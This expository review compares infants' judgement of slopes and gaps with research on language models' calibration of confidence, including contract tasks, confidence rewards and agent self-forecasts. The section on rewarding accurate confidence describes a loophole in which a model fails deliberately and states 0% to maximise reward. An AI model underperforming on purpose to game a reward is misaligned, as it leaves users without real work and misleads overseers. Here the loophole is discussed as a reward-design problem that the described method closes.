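The main example is an earlier experiment with 14-month-olds, whose borderline slopes ranged from 6 to 28 degrees. They tried to walk on 94% of trials at their borderline and on 11% of trials on slopes 18 degrees steeper. On riskier slopes, they waited longer, touched the slope more often and changed position more. On every slope steeper than their borderline, they changed position more than once per trial on average. Getting into a sliding position takes only one change, so they seem to have been testing several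 positions before choosing. Most used more than one way of getting down during the session.

Adolph and colleagues propose that infants begin with the check that takes the least effort, a glance, and move to more demanding ones only if needed. If the ground looks fine, the infant keeps walking. If it looks doubtful, the infant stops and feels it with a foot, which gives a small sample of the forces involved in walking down. If that feels unsafe, the infant tries other positions. Adolph and colleagues inferred this order from what each check is good for, since nobody had yet analysed the sequence of behaviours within trials.

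Infants who see no reason for doubt at first glance don't check further. Toddlers placed a few steps from a slippery slope responded to its steepness but not to its slipperiness, even after several falls. When the slope was steep enough to make them stop and touch it, they used what they felt to choose well, but they didn't know from looking that they needed to touch it.

New crawlers often explore a slope at length and fall anyway, as if they can't yet tell what the information means for their balance. The youngest crawlers also never tried other ways down, though they could already make the necessary movements. Exploration alone doesn't produce good judgement, and exploring more isn't always a sign of progress.

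These findings are correlational, because infants choose when to explore. Adolph and colleagues cite a direct test in which adults wore platform shoes and judged what they could do with their longer legs. Adults who could shuffle and sway between trials adjusted quickly, while those who had to stand stiffly against a wall kept making errors. At least in adults, small, seemingly idle movements supply information that people need to judge their own abilities.

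### Learning to learn

Adolph calls what infants acquire "learning to learn", a phrase she took from the psychologist Harry Harlow. Harlow's monkeys had to choose between two objects, one of which hid food. At first a monkey needed many tries to learn which object was right in each new pair. After hundreds of pairs, it needed only one. It had learned to stay with the first object it tried if it found food there and to switch if it didn't, a strategy that worked on objects it had never seen.

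In Adolph's (2000) account, infants learn how to stay balanced. The body always sways a little, and it falls if it sways further than the muscles can correct. A steep slope narrows the range of safe sway. Over weeks in a posture, an infant learns what keeps it upright in that posture, including which muscles to use and how the view shifts as the body tips. It also learns which movements reveal how far it can sway without falling, such as rocking over the hands for a crawler or probing with a foot for a walker. At the top of a ramp, it makes those movements and uses what it feels to decide what to do.

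On this account, an infant works out whether a slope is too steep each time it meets one, using the body it has that day, so it doesn't need to remember that 20 degrees is too steep. Infants can grow by as much as 2 cm in a day. Each posture involves different muscles, a different view and different ways of testing the ground, so practice in one should help little with another.

Adolph's 2008 article lists three things to expect if this is right. First, infants in a familiar posture should cope with obstacles they have never met. Infants who had not practised on the laboratory ramp did so, and experienced infants also responded sensibly to gaps and bridges the first time they saw them. Second, infants' solutions should be varied and sometimes new. In one experiment, toddlers had to cross narrow bridges with only a wobbly rubber handrail, which the experimenters expected to help little. Most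 found a way to use it, for example by leaning back against it like a windsurfer. Third, good judgement should disappear when the posture changes, as it does when crawlers start to walk.

Several points count against the simpler explanation that infants learn that steep slopes are dangerous. Infants with no practice on the ramp also refused risky slopes, though they had no falls there to learn from. A fixed rule about steepness would soon be wrong, because the borderline between safe and risky slopes changes from week to week. And a child who had learned that a certain slope was dangerous should avoid it whether crawling or walking, but infants who refused a slope as crawlers set off down it as new walkers.

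The overcautious crawlers fit Adolph's account less well. They avoided slopes they used to manage, as we would expect from children who had come to associate slopes with falling. Learning to learn may be the better explanation for most infants, but some may also learn this simpler association.

Infants do not seem to be learning a fear of heights. Adolph tested nine-month-olds at the edge of an adjustable gap. They avoided gaps too wide for them when sitting, a posture they had practised for longer, but repeatedly fell into such gaps when crawling. The drop was equally deep, so a fear of heights should have stopped them both times. Toddlers on bridges were also wary of narrow planks but indifferent to the height of the fall.

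Fear of heights could explain the gap results if height looked different to sitting and crawling infants and they had to acquire the fear separately in each posture. But the fear would also have to grow with practice in the posture and change with each infant's limit, and it would then predict almost the same behaviour as Adolph's account.

Crawling and walking teach infants to judge only some dangers. *Infant Drowning Prevention*, a review, describes an experiment by Burnay and colleagues in which a 10-degree ramp led into water 75 cm deep. Of 77 infants, 62% went in until the water touched their chins, and those with more crawling or walking experience were no more likely to stop. In a similar test with a sheer drop into water, 30% of 102 infants fell in. The infants at the drop lived in Portugal and those on the ramp in New Zealand, so the difference may not be entirely due to the ramp.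 Still, experience seems to have taught the infants to judge whether they could keep their balance, which is easy on a gentle slope, and months of walking around at home would not have taught them that deep water is dangerous.

### Falls and ordinary steps

*How Do You Learn to Walk?*, a 2012 study of infants at play, counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour among walkers aged 12 to 19 months. At that rate, six active hours of practice would include about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda give both steps and falls for 12-month-olds, and the last column divides steps by falls.

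| | Steps per hour | Falls per hour | Steps per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced crawlers, 12 months | 636 | 17 | 37 |
| New walkers, 12 months | 1,456 | 32 | 46 |
| All walkers, 12 to 19 months | 2,368 | 17 | 139 |

New walkers fall more often per hour than crawlers only because they move so much more. Per step, they fall slightly less often.

Adolph doubts that falls teach infants their limits. In her 2019 review, she states that feedback from errors neither helps nor hinders learning to learn. Most everyday falls have little effect on a baby. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that infants at play rarely cry after a fall and are usually playing again within two seconds. They go back to the same places and toys, and walk as much as before. Because infants are small and slow, a fall involves about one eighteenth of the energy it would at adult size and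 speed.

Infants have good reason not to conclude much about a place from a single fall. If they avoided every place where they fell, they would soon have nowhere left to walk. Most falls come from weak legs, a turn of the head or a foot in the way, and have little to do with where they happen.

A child who gets up and carries on after a fall may still have learned from it, just as a beginner on skis may lean differently on the next run. Adolph's descriptions of falling also vary. In 2008 she called falling down a slope or into a gap an aversive consequence that motivated infants to respond well. Infants may mind those falls more than the ones at home, although an experimenter usually catches them.

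Children can learn from falling when they fall in the same place every time. Joh and Adolph (2006), in *Learning from falling*, had adults and children of five ages, from 15 to 39 months, walk towards a foam pit with distinctive markings. Everyone fell in on the first trial. Adults could learn to avoid the pit after one fall, while every age group of children needed several trials. More of the older children than the younger ones learned in one trial.

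In a later foam-pit experiment, researchers followed infants from 10.5 to 15 months of age. Some consistently avoided the pit. Others kept falling in, but their behaviour around the pit changed in ways that it didn't on solid ground, as if they had learned what would happen and didn't mind. A researcher who counted only falls would have concluded that these infants had learned nothing. Some beginners on the slopes may also have learned what would happen and not minded, although Adolph takes their repeated falls as evidence that they don't learn within a session.

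The infants who avoided the pit also carried some of their learning over from crawling to walking. Recognising a marked pit may be a different kind of learning from judging slopes, since infants don't need to know their own limits to avoid a pit that no one can cross.

### A simulated robot that falls for free

The same infant can't learn to walk twice under different penalties for falling, so Ossmy and colleagues used a simulated two-legged robot. It learned through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries variations and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The robot earned reward for covering distance towards a series of targets and lost some for overshooting a stop. In most versions, it also lost reward for each fall.

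The targets came from the paths that 75 infants, aged 15 months, walked in a playroom. The researchers sorted the infants into five groups by how varied their walking was and made a one-hour training path from each group. They set the penalty for a fall at 0, 2.5, 5, 10 or 500 points, with 5 as the standard. After training, the robot walked for an hour on the path it had practised or on one of the other four. The researchers ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 12,500 simulations.

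The robot walked farthest and best after training with no penalty, and worst with the penalty of 500. Lower penalties usually helped more on unfamiliar paths. The final test still deducted the standard 5 points per fall from the walking-quality score, so training without a penalty produced a better walker even when falls counted against it.

The penalty had a real but small effect. On the practised paths, the published statistics imply that it accounted for only about 1.4% of the run-to-run variation in distance. Even with no penalty, a fall lost the robot time and therefore reduced its reward.

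The larger problem with applying the simulations to judging slopes is that the robot never had to decide whether to go. It could already walk slowly before training, and its task was to follow a set path faster and more steadily. The simulations support the idea that harmless falls help a beginner learn to walk, but they don't test whether those falls also teach a beginner when not to walk.

If infants don't learn to judge slopes mainly from individual falls, they must learn from something in the large amount of ordinary walking they do. Adolph suspects that variety matters more than quantity, and doubts that infants would learn to judge slopes by taking the same number of steps on a treadmill. In earlier simulations by her group, robots trained on infants' winding paths later played football better than robots trained on straight lines, circles and squares. Again, this is evidence about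 walking skill and only indirectly about judgement.

### Age, experience and cause

By following the same infants, Adolph could show that individual children really do improve, and that the improvement takes weeks. It is harder to show that experience causes it. For any child,

$$\text{walking experience} = \text{age} - \text{age at first steps}$$

A child's age and experience increase together, so the record of one child in one posture can't separate the effect of practice from that of a growing brain or better eyesight. To separate them, researchers have to compare children who started crawling or walking at different ages, but early starters may differ from late ones in other ways, as in the one-time tests.

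In every design she used, Adolph found that experience predicted good decisions better than age did. The start of walking is stronger evidence, because a child's walking experience begins at zero while its age keeps rising. If general maturation had made the infants careful, they should have stayed careful when they began to walk. Some slower change specific to upright balance could still be responsible.

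The repeated tests also helped to rule out the possibility that infants rely on being caught. Karasik and colleagues point out that infants in the longitudinal work became more cautious, when they should have become bolder with each rescue if they were relying on being caught.

The starting date of a skill is also less definite than the formula implies. Infants may walk one day and not again for several days. Of 261 daily records of motor skills, only 16% showed a single switch from unable to able. When Adolph's team kept one observation a month from the same records, 93% showed a single switch. Tests spaced weeks apart could likewise make an irregular improvement in judgement look smooth.

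Adolph doesn't treat experience as an explanation, because the number of days since an infant's first step only stands in for what the infant did on those days, which might include taking steps, falling, carrying toys or climbing over cushions. To find out which of these matters, she proposes recording every bout of movement each day, along with what the infant was wearing and carrying, and testing the infant's judgement repeatedly over the same weeks. A more practical option is to give some infants extra practice with varied surfaces and loads, and her laboratory had begun such training studies by 2019.

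## AI systems after feedback and after training

Researchers can control exactly what a language model learns from, but they can't control how often an infant falls while excluding all other experience. They can show the model the results of its earlier attempts within a session. This doesn't change its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, so the lesson is lost when the session ends unless someone copies the record into the next one. They can also train the model, which adjusts its parameters and affects every later session.

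### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues tested learning within a session with the coding contracts described earlier. Each model received nine offers in a row, with \$1 to gain or lose on each. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed the tests. It could still see all the earlier offers, submissions and results.

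The researchers used 271 short programming tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so that they could make half of the contracts solvable. They used each of the $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts once, filling it with randomly drawn tasks. A run of failures therefore did not help predict whether the next contract was solvable. A model could learn only how often it failed overall and what kinds of task it failed.

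Let $a_s$ be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and $a_u$ the share of unsolvable ones. Its average profit per offer, in dollars, is

$$\text{profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}a_s - \tfrac{1}{2}a_u$$

With perfect foresight, $a_s$ is 1 and $a_u$ is 0, which gives the 50 cents per offer mentioned earlier.

The average profit in dollars equals the rough AUROC used earlier for infants' attempts, minus 0.5. At the same rates of pay, the 12-month-old crawlers would have earned an average of 30 cents a trial on slopes 10 degrees shallower and steeper than their limits, and the new walkers 11 cents.

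GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate stayed high over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more as it accepted fewer offers. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. More capable models tended to learn more from the results, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models were still overconfident after eight contracts, with average forecasts above 50%.

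### Better decisions from the same forecasts

Sonnet 3.5's profit rose although its AUROC didn't. AUROC improved only slightly in most of the other models and got worse in several smaller ones. A model can make better decisions without getting better at distinguishing the tasks it can do from those it can't, because its profit also depends on its threshold for accepting a task.

Suppose a model gives only two forecasts, 90% and 80%. It gives 90% to 70% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and 80% to the rest, so its AUROC is 0.65. If it accepts contracts above 50%, it accepts every contract and earns nothing. If it accepts only contracts above 85%, it earns 15 cents per offer. Its forecasts, and therefore its AUROC, are the same in both cases. The first cut-off is below both forecasts, so the model's decisions don't use the difference between them.

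Barkan and colleagues estimated this cut-off for each model by finding, at every level of profit so far, the stated probability that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. The models kept to these cut-offs quite consistently. As in the earlier rule for when to try, a cut-off of 80% implies that losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. Every model was averse to risk by this measure, and Barkan and colleagues conclude that this is why a small drop in confidence led to a large drop in acceptances.

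A high cut-off could also come from a model that weighed gains and losses equally but treated its own "80%" as meaning about 50%. If Sonnet 3.5 did this, it had learned something about its ability that its stated probabilities didn't reflect. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

The models that became more selective may have done so partly because of their instructions, which said that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence and that the model should be more careful afterwards. However, GPT-4.1 had the same instructions and hardly changed.

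The feedback was also one-sided, because a model that declined a contract got no evidence of whether it could have done it. Such feedback can correct overconfidence but can't reveal excessive caution. The overcautious crawlers had the same problem, since an infant who refuses a slope doesn't learn whether it could have managed it.

### Carrying a record into new questions

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback on one set of questions helps models with others. Each model first answered 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stating its confidence each time. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a correct answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187. The researchers then put the full record, including a running verdict such as "overconfident", before every new question. The new questions covered trivia,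 academic subjects and school maths.

After reading a record of 50 scored examples of their own overconfidence, four models were, on average, only slightly less overconfident on other material. Their average calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.279. The complete method reached 0.130, but it also told the models to think step by step, and that instruction without the record reached 0.166. Average AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.658, with gains in two models and losses in the other two. The models gave these ratings along with their answers, so the ratings aren't strictly forecasts.

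Some models changed their decisions within five contracts, whereas infants improved over weeks but hardly at all within an afternoon. For a language model, training is the closer counterpart to those weeks.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. It answered 63% of them correctly, with an AUROC of 0.50, a calibration error of 0.37 and a Brier score of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same three scores.

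The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence as well. If $c$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a squared-error reward is $1-(c-Y)^2$. When the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

$$1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

The stated confidence $c$ doesn't affect the term $p(1-p)$. The last term is zero when $c = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. If the true chance is 20%, the average reward is 0.84 for stating 20%, 0.80 for stating 0% and 0.48 for stating 80%.

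Some similar-looking rewards lack this property. With a reward of $1-|c-Y|$, the same model would earn 0.68 by stating 20% and 0.80 by stating 0%, so it would earn the most by rounding every forecast to 0 or 100%.

A reward for accurate confidence alone has a loophole, because a model that fails on purpose and states 0% is always right about itself. Damani and colleagues close it by adding the ordinary reward for a correct answer:

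$$R = Y - (c-Y)^2$$

A model that states its true chance $p$ now earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. With an 80% chance of success it earns 0.64, and by failing deliberately it earns nothing, so better answers always increase its average reward. This doesn't work with every scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalises a confident error without limit, a model with a 50% chance would average −0.19 by stating that chance accurately, and would do better by failing on purpose and scoring zero.

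After training with the combined reward, the model answered 62% of the questions correctly, its calibration error fell to 0.03, and its AUROC rose to 0.69. However, the model stated its confidence after reasoning and answering, so it was still rating finished work.

### An agent that forecasts at every step

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara, applies a squared-error reward to agents. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game where an agent does household chores by typing commands. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, each forecast earned a reward based on its squared distance from the outcome, in addition to the reward for success. Training ran for 120 rounds, with six attempts at each of four tasks per round, or 2,880 attempts.

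The table shows results on tasks that weren't used in training. One control agent earned rewards for success and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for how accurate that confidence was. Both trained versions in the table used squared error plus a small bonus, which favoured forecasts near 50% in one version and forecasts that differed from the average for the same task in the other.

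| | Tasks completed | AUROC, first three steps | Calibration error, all steps | Brier score, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.689 | 0.419 | 0.250 |
| Control | 18.8% | 0.708 | 0.429 | 0.253 |
| Squared error, mid-range bonus | 19.4% | 0.761 | 0.115 | 0.052 |
| Squared error, variety bonus | 18.9% | 0.790 | 0.054 | 0.044 |

Two other versions weighted successes and failures equally and had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.737. None of the four versions completed noticeably fewer tasks than the untrained agent.

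The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks because much of it, as Hathidara acknowledges, comes from the agent learning how rare success is. Failed attempts run much longer than successful ones, so only about 5% of all steps belong to an attempt that succeeds. The untrained agent's forecasts averaged 48%, and training lowered the average to between 8% and 16%. An agent that forecast the average success rate across steps every time would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the four trained versions.

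The rise in AUROC can't come from learning an average. Training also made the highest early forecasts more useful. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

### Easy tasks, late steps and good attempts

An agent's forecasts may separate success from failure because the agent recognises which tasks are easy for it, or because it sees that the current attempt is going well. The forecasts may also just follow the step number. Long attempts usually fail, so a rule that uses only the step number, and gives later steps lower scores, reaches an AUROC of 0.817 over all steps, better than the untrained agent's 0.740 and any of the trained agents. During the first three steps the rule does no better than guessing, so Hathidara concentrates on those steps.

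Differences in task difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task six times, succeeds five times and states 70% confidence each time. It then attempts a hard task six times, succeeds once and states 20% each time. Comparing every success with every failure gives an AUROC of 0.83. Within each task, however, the AUROC is 0.5, because the agent states the same confidence for its successes and its failures.

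Hathidara therefore computed the AUROC in several ways. To isolate the effect of task difficulty, one version replaces each forecast with the agent's average for that task. Another compares only attempts at the same task, and the strictest compares only attempts at the same task and the same step number.

| What the forecasts must tell apart | Untrained | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Any success from any failure, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
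| Tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Attempts at the same task, same step, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The trained agents were much better at recognising tasks they would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. For an infant, the first skill would be judging the slope, and the second would be sensing whether a particular descent will end in a fall.

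The untrained agent already ranked tasks well, though, and only the version with the variety bonus improved on it by more than chance could easily explain. If the agent had tried only the half of the tasks it was most confident about, it would have succeeded on about 36% of them before training and 35% or 36% after.

Training mainly made this knowledge available sooner. In a separate check with the randomness in its replies turned off, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks, and its forecasts became informative only after the game had responded to its actions. After training, the first forecast, which is the one that matters for deciding whether to let an agent start, had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70.

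The results on attempts at the same task are uncertain. Only tasks with both a success and a failure can contribute, and each agent had 15 to 20 of these, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. In TextWorld, another text game, a newly trained agent did get better at telling attempts apart in the first three steps, but a control agent trained only on format did about as well.

### Training a forecast made before the attempt

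A single attempt at a question is a noisy measure of a model's chance of success. In *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model states its confidence and then answers, repeating this several times for each question. The reward compares each stated confidence with the share of those attempts that succeeded. Under squared error, the best forecast is the same whether the target is one result or the average, but the average varies much less.

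The target also changes as the model improves. Earlier methods recorded a model's successes and failures once and trained a predictor on that fixed list. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, such predictors tend to learn surface features, such as the problem's difficulty, and miss the model's own uncertainty. With the changing target, the calibration error of a small model trained only on maths fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions.

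Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, got a very different result with a simplified version of this method. Their larger model had a calibration error of 0.023 on maths, but its AUROC was 0.508. It answered 83% of the questions correctly and seems to have forecast roughly an 83% chance of success for all of them. On a set of obscure factual questions, it was right 5% of the time and its calibration error was 0.756, so it was probably still forecasting about 80%.

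Finlay and colleagues also explain how forecasts can become stuck like this. In this type of training, a model makes several attempts at one question, and the training reinforces those that earned more than the average. All the attempts have the same target for the forecast, so their forecast rewards are nearly equal, and the large differences in reward between right and wrong answers outweigh the small differences between forecasts. Li, Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the forecast reward only to the words that state the forecast. Finlay and colleagues train the forecast alone for a while before adding the other rewards. Their method then produces a second estimate after the answer. Their main results are for that estimate, so they don't show how good the forecasts made before the answer are.

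### Whether the gains carry over

Damani and colleagues tested their model on six sets of questions unlike those in its training. Its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.03 on the trained task. The error on the new sets had been 0.40 before training, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 0.46. AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.69 on the trained task. The model's confidence therefore separated correct from incorrect answers about as well on the new questions, but it matched the model's actual accuracy less closely. The P(IK) forecasts had a similar weakness on new tasks, which a record of results on those tasks could help to correct.

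Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found a sharper drop in improvement outside the trained subjects. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how often the answers agreed, converted that into a realistic probability and trained GPT-4.1-mini to state it. On new questions in the trained subjects, calibration error fell by 0.57 and AUROC rose by 0.17. On medicine, law and common misconceptions, which the training hadn't covered, the average improvements were 0.03 and 0.05, and on misconceptions the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The gap looks larger than it should because the model started out much worse calibrated on the trained subjects and so had more room to improve there.

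Steyvers and colleagues also had the model look at two questions and, before answering either, choose the one it was more likely to get right. Training on this task didn't improve the model's confidence ratings for single answers, nor did training on those ratings improve its choices, even though a model could choose by rating its confidence on both questions and picking the one it rated higher. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1-mini's performance on each. In a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, it improved the ratings but led to worse choices than training on choices alone.

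The trained numbers may also be of little use to someone who can tolerate few errors. Suppose a model states 99% for 600 of its 1,000 answers, and 8% of those are wrong. A user who accepts at most 5% errors can't use any of the 600, because their identical scores don't show which are safest. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to rewards that score each answer separately, which in practice push stated confidence towards 0 and 100%. In principle, the squared-error reward is highest on average when stated confidence equals the true probability, so this is a failure of training rather than of the formula.

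Their alternative pools answers to many questions and finds the confidence level above which the error rate is acceptably low. It rewards the model for placing correct answers above that level and wrong answers below it, and for varying its confidence scores. On maths, the share of answers a user could accept while keeping errors to 5% rose from 0.8% with Damani and colleagues' reward to 42.4%. For a model trained on multi-paragraph questions and tested on other subjects, the share rose from 12.3% to 23.6%.

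These tests of carry-over all used short-answer questions. Agents arguably need the training more, since *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports severe overconfidence in agents that rely on search results, which are often unreliable. Hathidara describes the TextWorld experiment as transfer, but that agent was trained in TextWorld. A real test of transfer would ask the agent trained on household chores for forecasts in a game it had never played.

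## Infants whose bodies or postures change

An infant who refuses steep slopes may be judging its own ability, or it may have learned only to avoid steep slopes. Researchers can tell these apart by changing the infant's body or posture while keeping the slope the same. For example, a toddler who can walk down a 16-degree ramp empty-handed may fall on it when carrying a heavy load. A toddler who judges only by steepness will treat the ramp the same way with or without the load.

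Comparing different infants is a weaker test of whether they judge their own ability, because a child who can manage steeper slopes may also be bolder. Following one child over months avoids this problem, but the child also grows older. If an infant's body or posture changes within one session, age and temperament stay the same.

Suppose the change lowers an infant's threshold by $\Delta$ degrees, and let $A(s)$ be its attempt rate at angle $s$. An infant who judges its own ability should shift its attempts by the same amount:

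$$A_{\text{after}}(s) = A_{\text{before}}(s + \Delta)$$

If $\Delta$ is 4, the infant treats a 16-degree slope as it used to treat a 20-degree one. An infant who judges by steepness alone has the same attempt curve before and after the change. If the change merely upsets an infant, the infant should refuse more often at every angle, even on nearly flat ground.

### Lead weights and feathers

Adolph and Avolio (2000), in *Walking infants adapt locomotion to changing body dimensions*, put shoulder packs on toddlers and observed them on safe and risky slopes. Some packs held lead weights and others weighed almost nothing. Since the toddlers wore a pack either way, any difference in their behavior had to come from the weight.

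The lead reduced the steepest slope that toddlers could walk down by 4 or 5 degrees. According to Adolph, experienced walkers correctly treated slopes that were safe in the light packs as risky in the heavy ones. For example, a toddler might walk down a 20-degree slope in the light pack but refuse it in the heavy one and attempt only a 16-degree slope. Since the toddler still attempts a slope it can manage in the heavy pack, it isn't refusing the steeper one just because the pack is uncomfortable.

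A few degrees make a large difference near an infant's limit. The imaginary toddler with a threshold of 18 degrees and a spread of 4 gets down a 14-degree slope 84% of the time. If a lead pack lowers the threshold by 4.5 degrees without changing the spread, success on that slope drops to 45%. On an 18-degree slope, it drops from 50% to 13%.

The toddlers can't have learned a rule about lead packs at home. They may have learned from falling during the session, since measuring a child's limit takes many trials, but infants' behavior on slopes generally changes little in an afternoon. More likely, they judged from the load itself, which they could feel with every step on flat ground before reaching the slope.

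Infants can recognise that they have lost some ability without knowing how to make up for it. In another experiment by Adolph's group, 14-month-olds carried a weight on one side of the body. Adults lean away from such a load to stay balanced, but the infants leaned towards it.

Growth changes infants' bodies in a similar way, but more slowly. Their weight nearly quadruples in the first two years. The weighted packs produced some of that change within minutes, and experienced walkers adjusted to it.

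### Slippery shoes and slippery slopes

Experimenters can also change an infant's grip. Karasik and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18-month-olds wore shoes with slippery Teflon soles. Infants of this age normally follow their mothers' advice only on slopes near the limit of their ability. In Teflon soles, they were unsure even about shallow slopes, and they followed the advice on slopes from 0 to 15 degrees.

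Friction can matter as much as steepness. A shoe resting on a slope starts to slide when

$$\tan s > \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the two surfaces grip. With a coefficient of 0.6, the shoe holds up to about 31 degrees, but with 0.2 it slides at about 11. A walking foot also pushes against the ground, so it can slip on gentler slopes than these.

Toddlers did much worse when the slope was slippery than when their shoes were. They could feel slippery soles at every step, but on a slippery slope they responded to the steepness and didn't notice the slipperiness until they touched the surface. A toddler who steps onto the slope may already be falling by the time they feel how slippery it is.

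Looking harder at the ground wouldn't help much. Joh, Adolph and colleagues (2006) found that people use shine to predict whether ground will be slippery, and that shine is a poor guide. People's judgements depended heavily on the colour of the surface, the lighting and how far away they stood, none of which changes the friction.

A fall on a slippery ramp is therefore weak evidence that a child misjudges its own body, because even a child who knows exactly how well it can balance will misjudge the ramp if it can't tell that the surface is slippery.

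### The same slope in two postures

New walkers can still crawl, so an experimenter can start an infant on hands and knees on one trial and on its feet on the next. Adolph did this in her 1997 study at 36 degrees, the steepest angle her ramp then reached. The infants refused the slope when they started on hands and knees, but when they started upright moments later, they tried to walk down it and fell. Adolph and colleagues report that infants alternated this way over several consecutive trials.

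Each infant's age, eyesight and temperament were the same on both trials, as was the ramp, so a rule about steepness can't explain the difference. If the infants learned anything from the crawling trials a minute earlier, it didn't help them.

New walkers frequently fell even when no one had stood them up at the top of the slope. When they came to the edge on hands and knees, they slid down safely if they stayed in that position, but they frequently stood themselves up and fell. Experienced walkers refused risky slopes, although the experimenters started them on their feet too. Both findings count against the objection that new walkers fell because being stood up at the top looked like an invitation to walk.

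Crawlers can also test the slope with their hands, but that can't be the whole explanation, because experienced walkers don't have this advantage and still do much better than beginners.

### Gaps when sitting and crawling

At nine months, most infants have been sitting for much longer than they have been crawling, so researchers can make the same kind of comparison before walking begins. In *Specificity of Learning*, Adolph tested 19 infants of this age at the edge of a gap 76 cm deep and adjustable up to 90 cm wide. In the sitting trials, an assistant held out a toy on a stick and the infant leaned forward to reach it. In the crawling trials, the toys lay on the far platform and the infant had to reach across with an arm and crawl over.

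The experimenter found each infant's limit in each posture with a staircase procedure like the one for slopes, then presented wider gaps.

| | Sitting | Crawling |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice | 104 days | 45 days |
| Average widest manageable gap | 26.6 cm | 10.1 cm |
| Range between infants | 20–32 cm | 2–18 cm |
| Trials on risky gaps that ended in a fall | 19% | 61% |

An infant who simply tried every gap up to 27 cm in either posture could produce much the same result. The infant would seem to judge gaps very well when sitting and recklessly when crawling, even without knowing anything about its ability in either posture. Adolph therefore compared the infants' responses to gaps of the same width in the two postures.

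Thirteen infants refused gaps of 14 to 32 cm more often when crawling than when sitting, but they still crawled into many gaps they could not cross. The other six tried every gap when crawling, including the 90 cm one, though they judged gaps accurately when sitting. So most of the infants had some sense that they could reach less far when crawling, but they greatly underestimated the difference.

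Infants tested their balance about equally often in both postures, by stretching out an arm and pulling it back, so the crawlers weren't careless about gathering information. Falling didn't correct their errors. When infants fell on their first try at a given width, the experimenter presented the same gap again, and the infants tried to cross it on 88% of those trials.

In the sitting trials of this experiment, the far platform always stood 90 cm away and only the toy moved, so the wide gap itself might have made the infants cautious. Adolph built a new apparatus that moved the platform in both the sitting and crawling trials, tested 17 more infants, and found the same pattern. Eight of them fell into the 90 cm gap when crawling but not when sitting.

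Sitting and crawling differ in more than practice, because a crawling infant has to move its whole body and a seated infant only has to reach. Infants always learn to sit first, so nobody can test infants who have had more practice crawling than sitting. But the 12-month-olds in the 2008 experiment had crawled for over three months and mostly refused slopes beyond their ability, so crawling doesn't by itself make infants reckless.

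### Cruising over a missing floor

Cruising infants step sideways while holding on to furniture. They are upright and use their legs, so cruising looks like preparation for walking. Adolph, Berger and Leo tested whether cruising also prepares infants to judge where they can step in *Developmental continuity?* (2011).

One experiment tested cruisers, infants who walk while holding on to a support, on a floor with a handrail above it. One version had an adjustable gap in the handrail and a solid floor, and the other had the gap in the floor and a solid handrail. Cruisers judged accurately how far they could stretch across the gap in the handrail. But they largely ignored gaps in the floor, and Adolph reports that they stepped into gaps 90 cm wide.

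Most of these infants could also crawl and had weeks of experience with floors, yet they didn't use that experience when cruising. They seem to have learned which support mattered for the way they were moving, which for cruising is mainly the rail, rather than that a body needs ground beneath it. It is also hard to blame the new walkers' mistakes on inexperience with standing, since the cruising infants had been standing for weeks and still misjudged the floor.

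### The case for transfer

Other researchers think crawling teaches infants a wariness of heights, which they keep when they start to walk. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes this wariness as acquired through moving around, because infants lack it when they are first in danger of falling.

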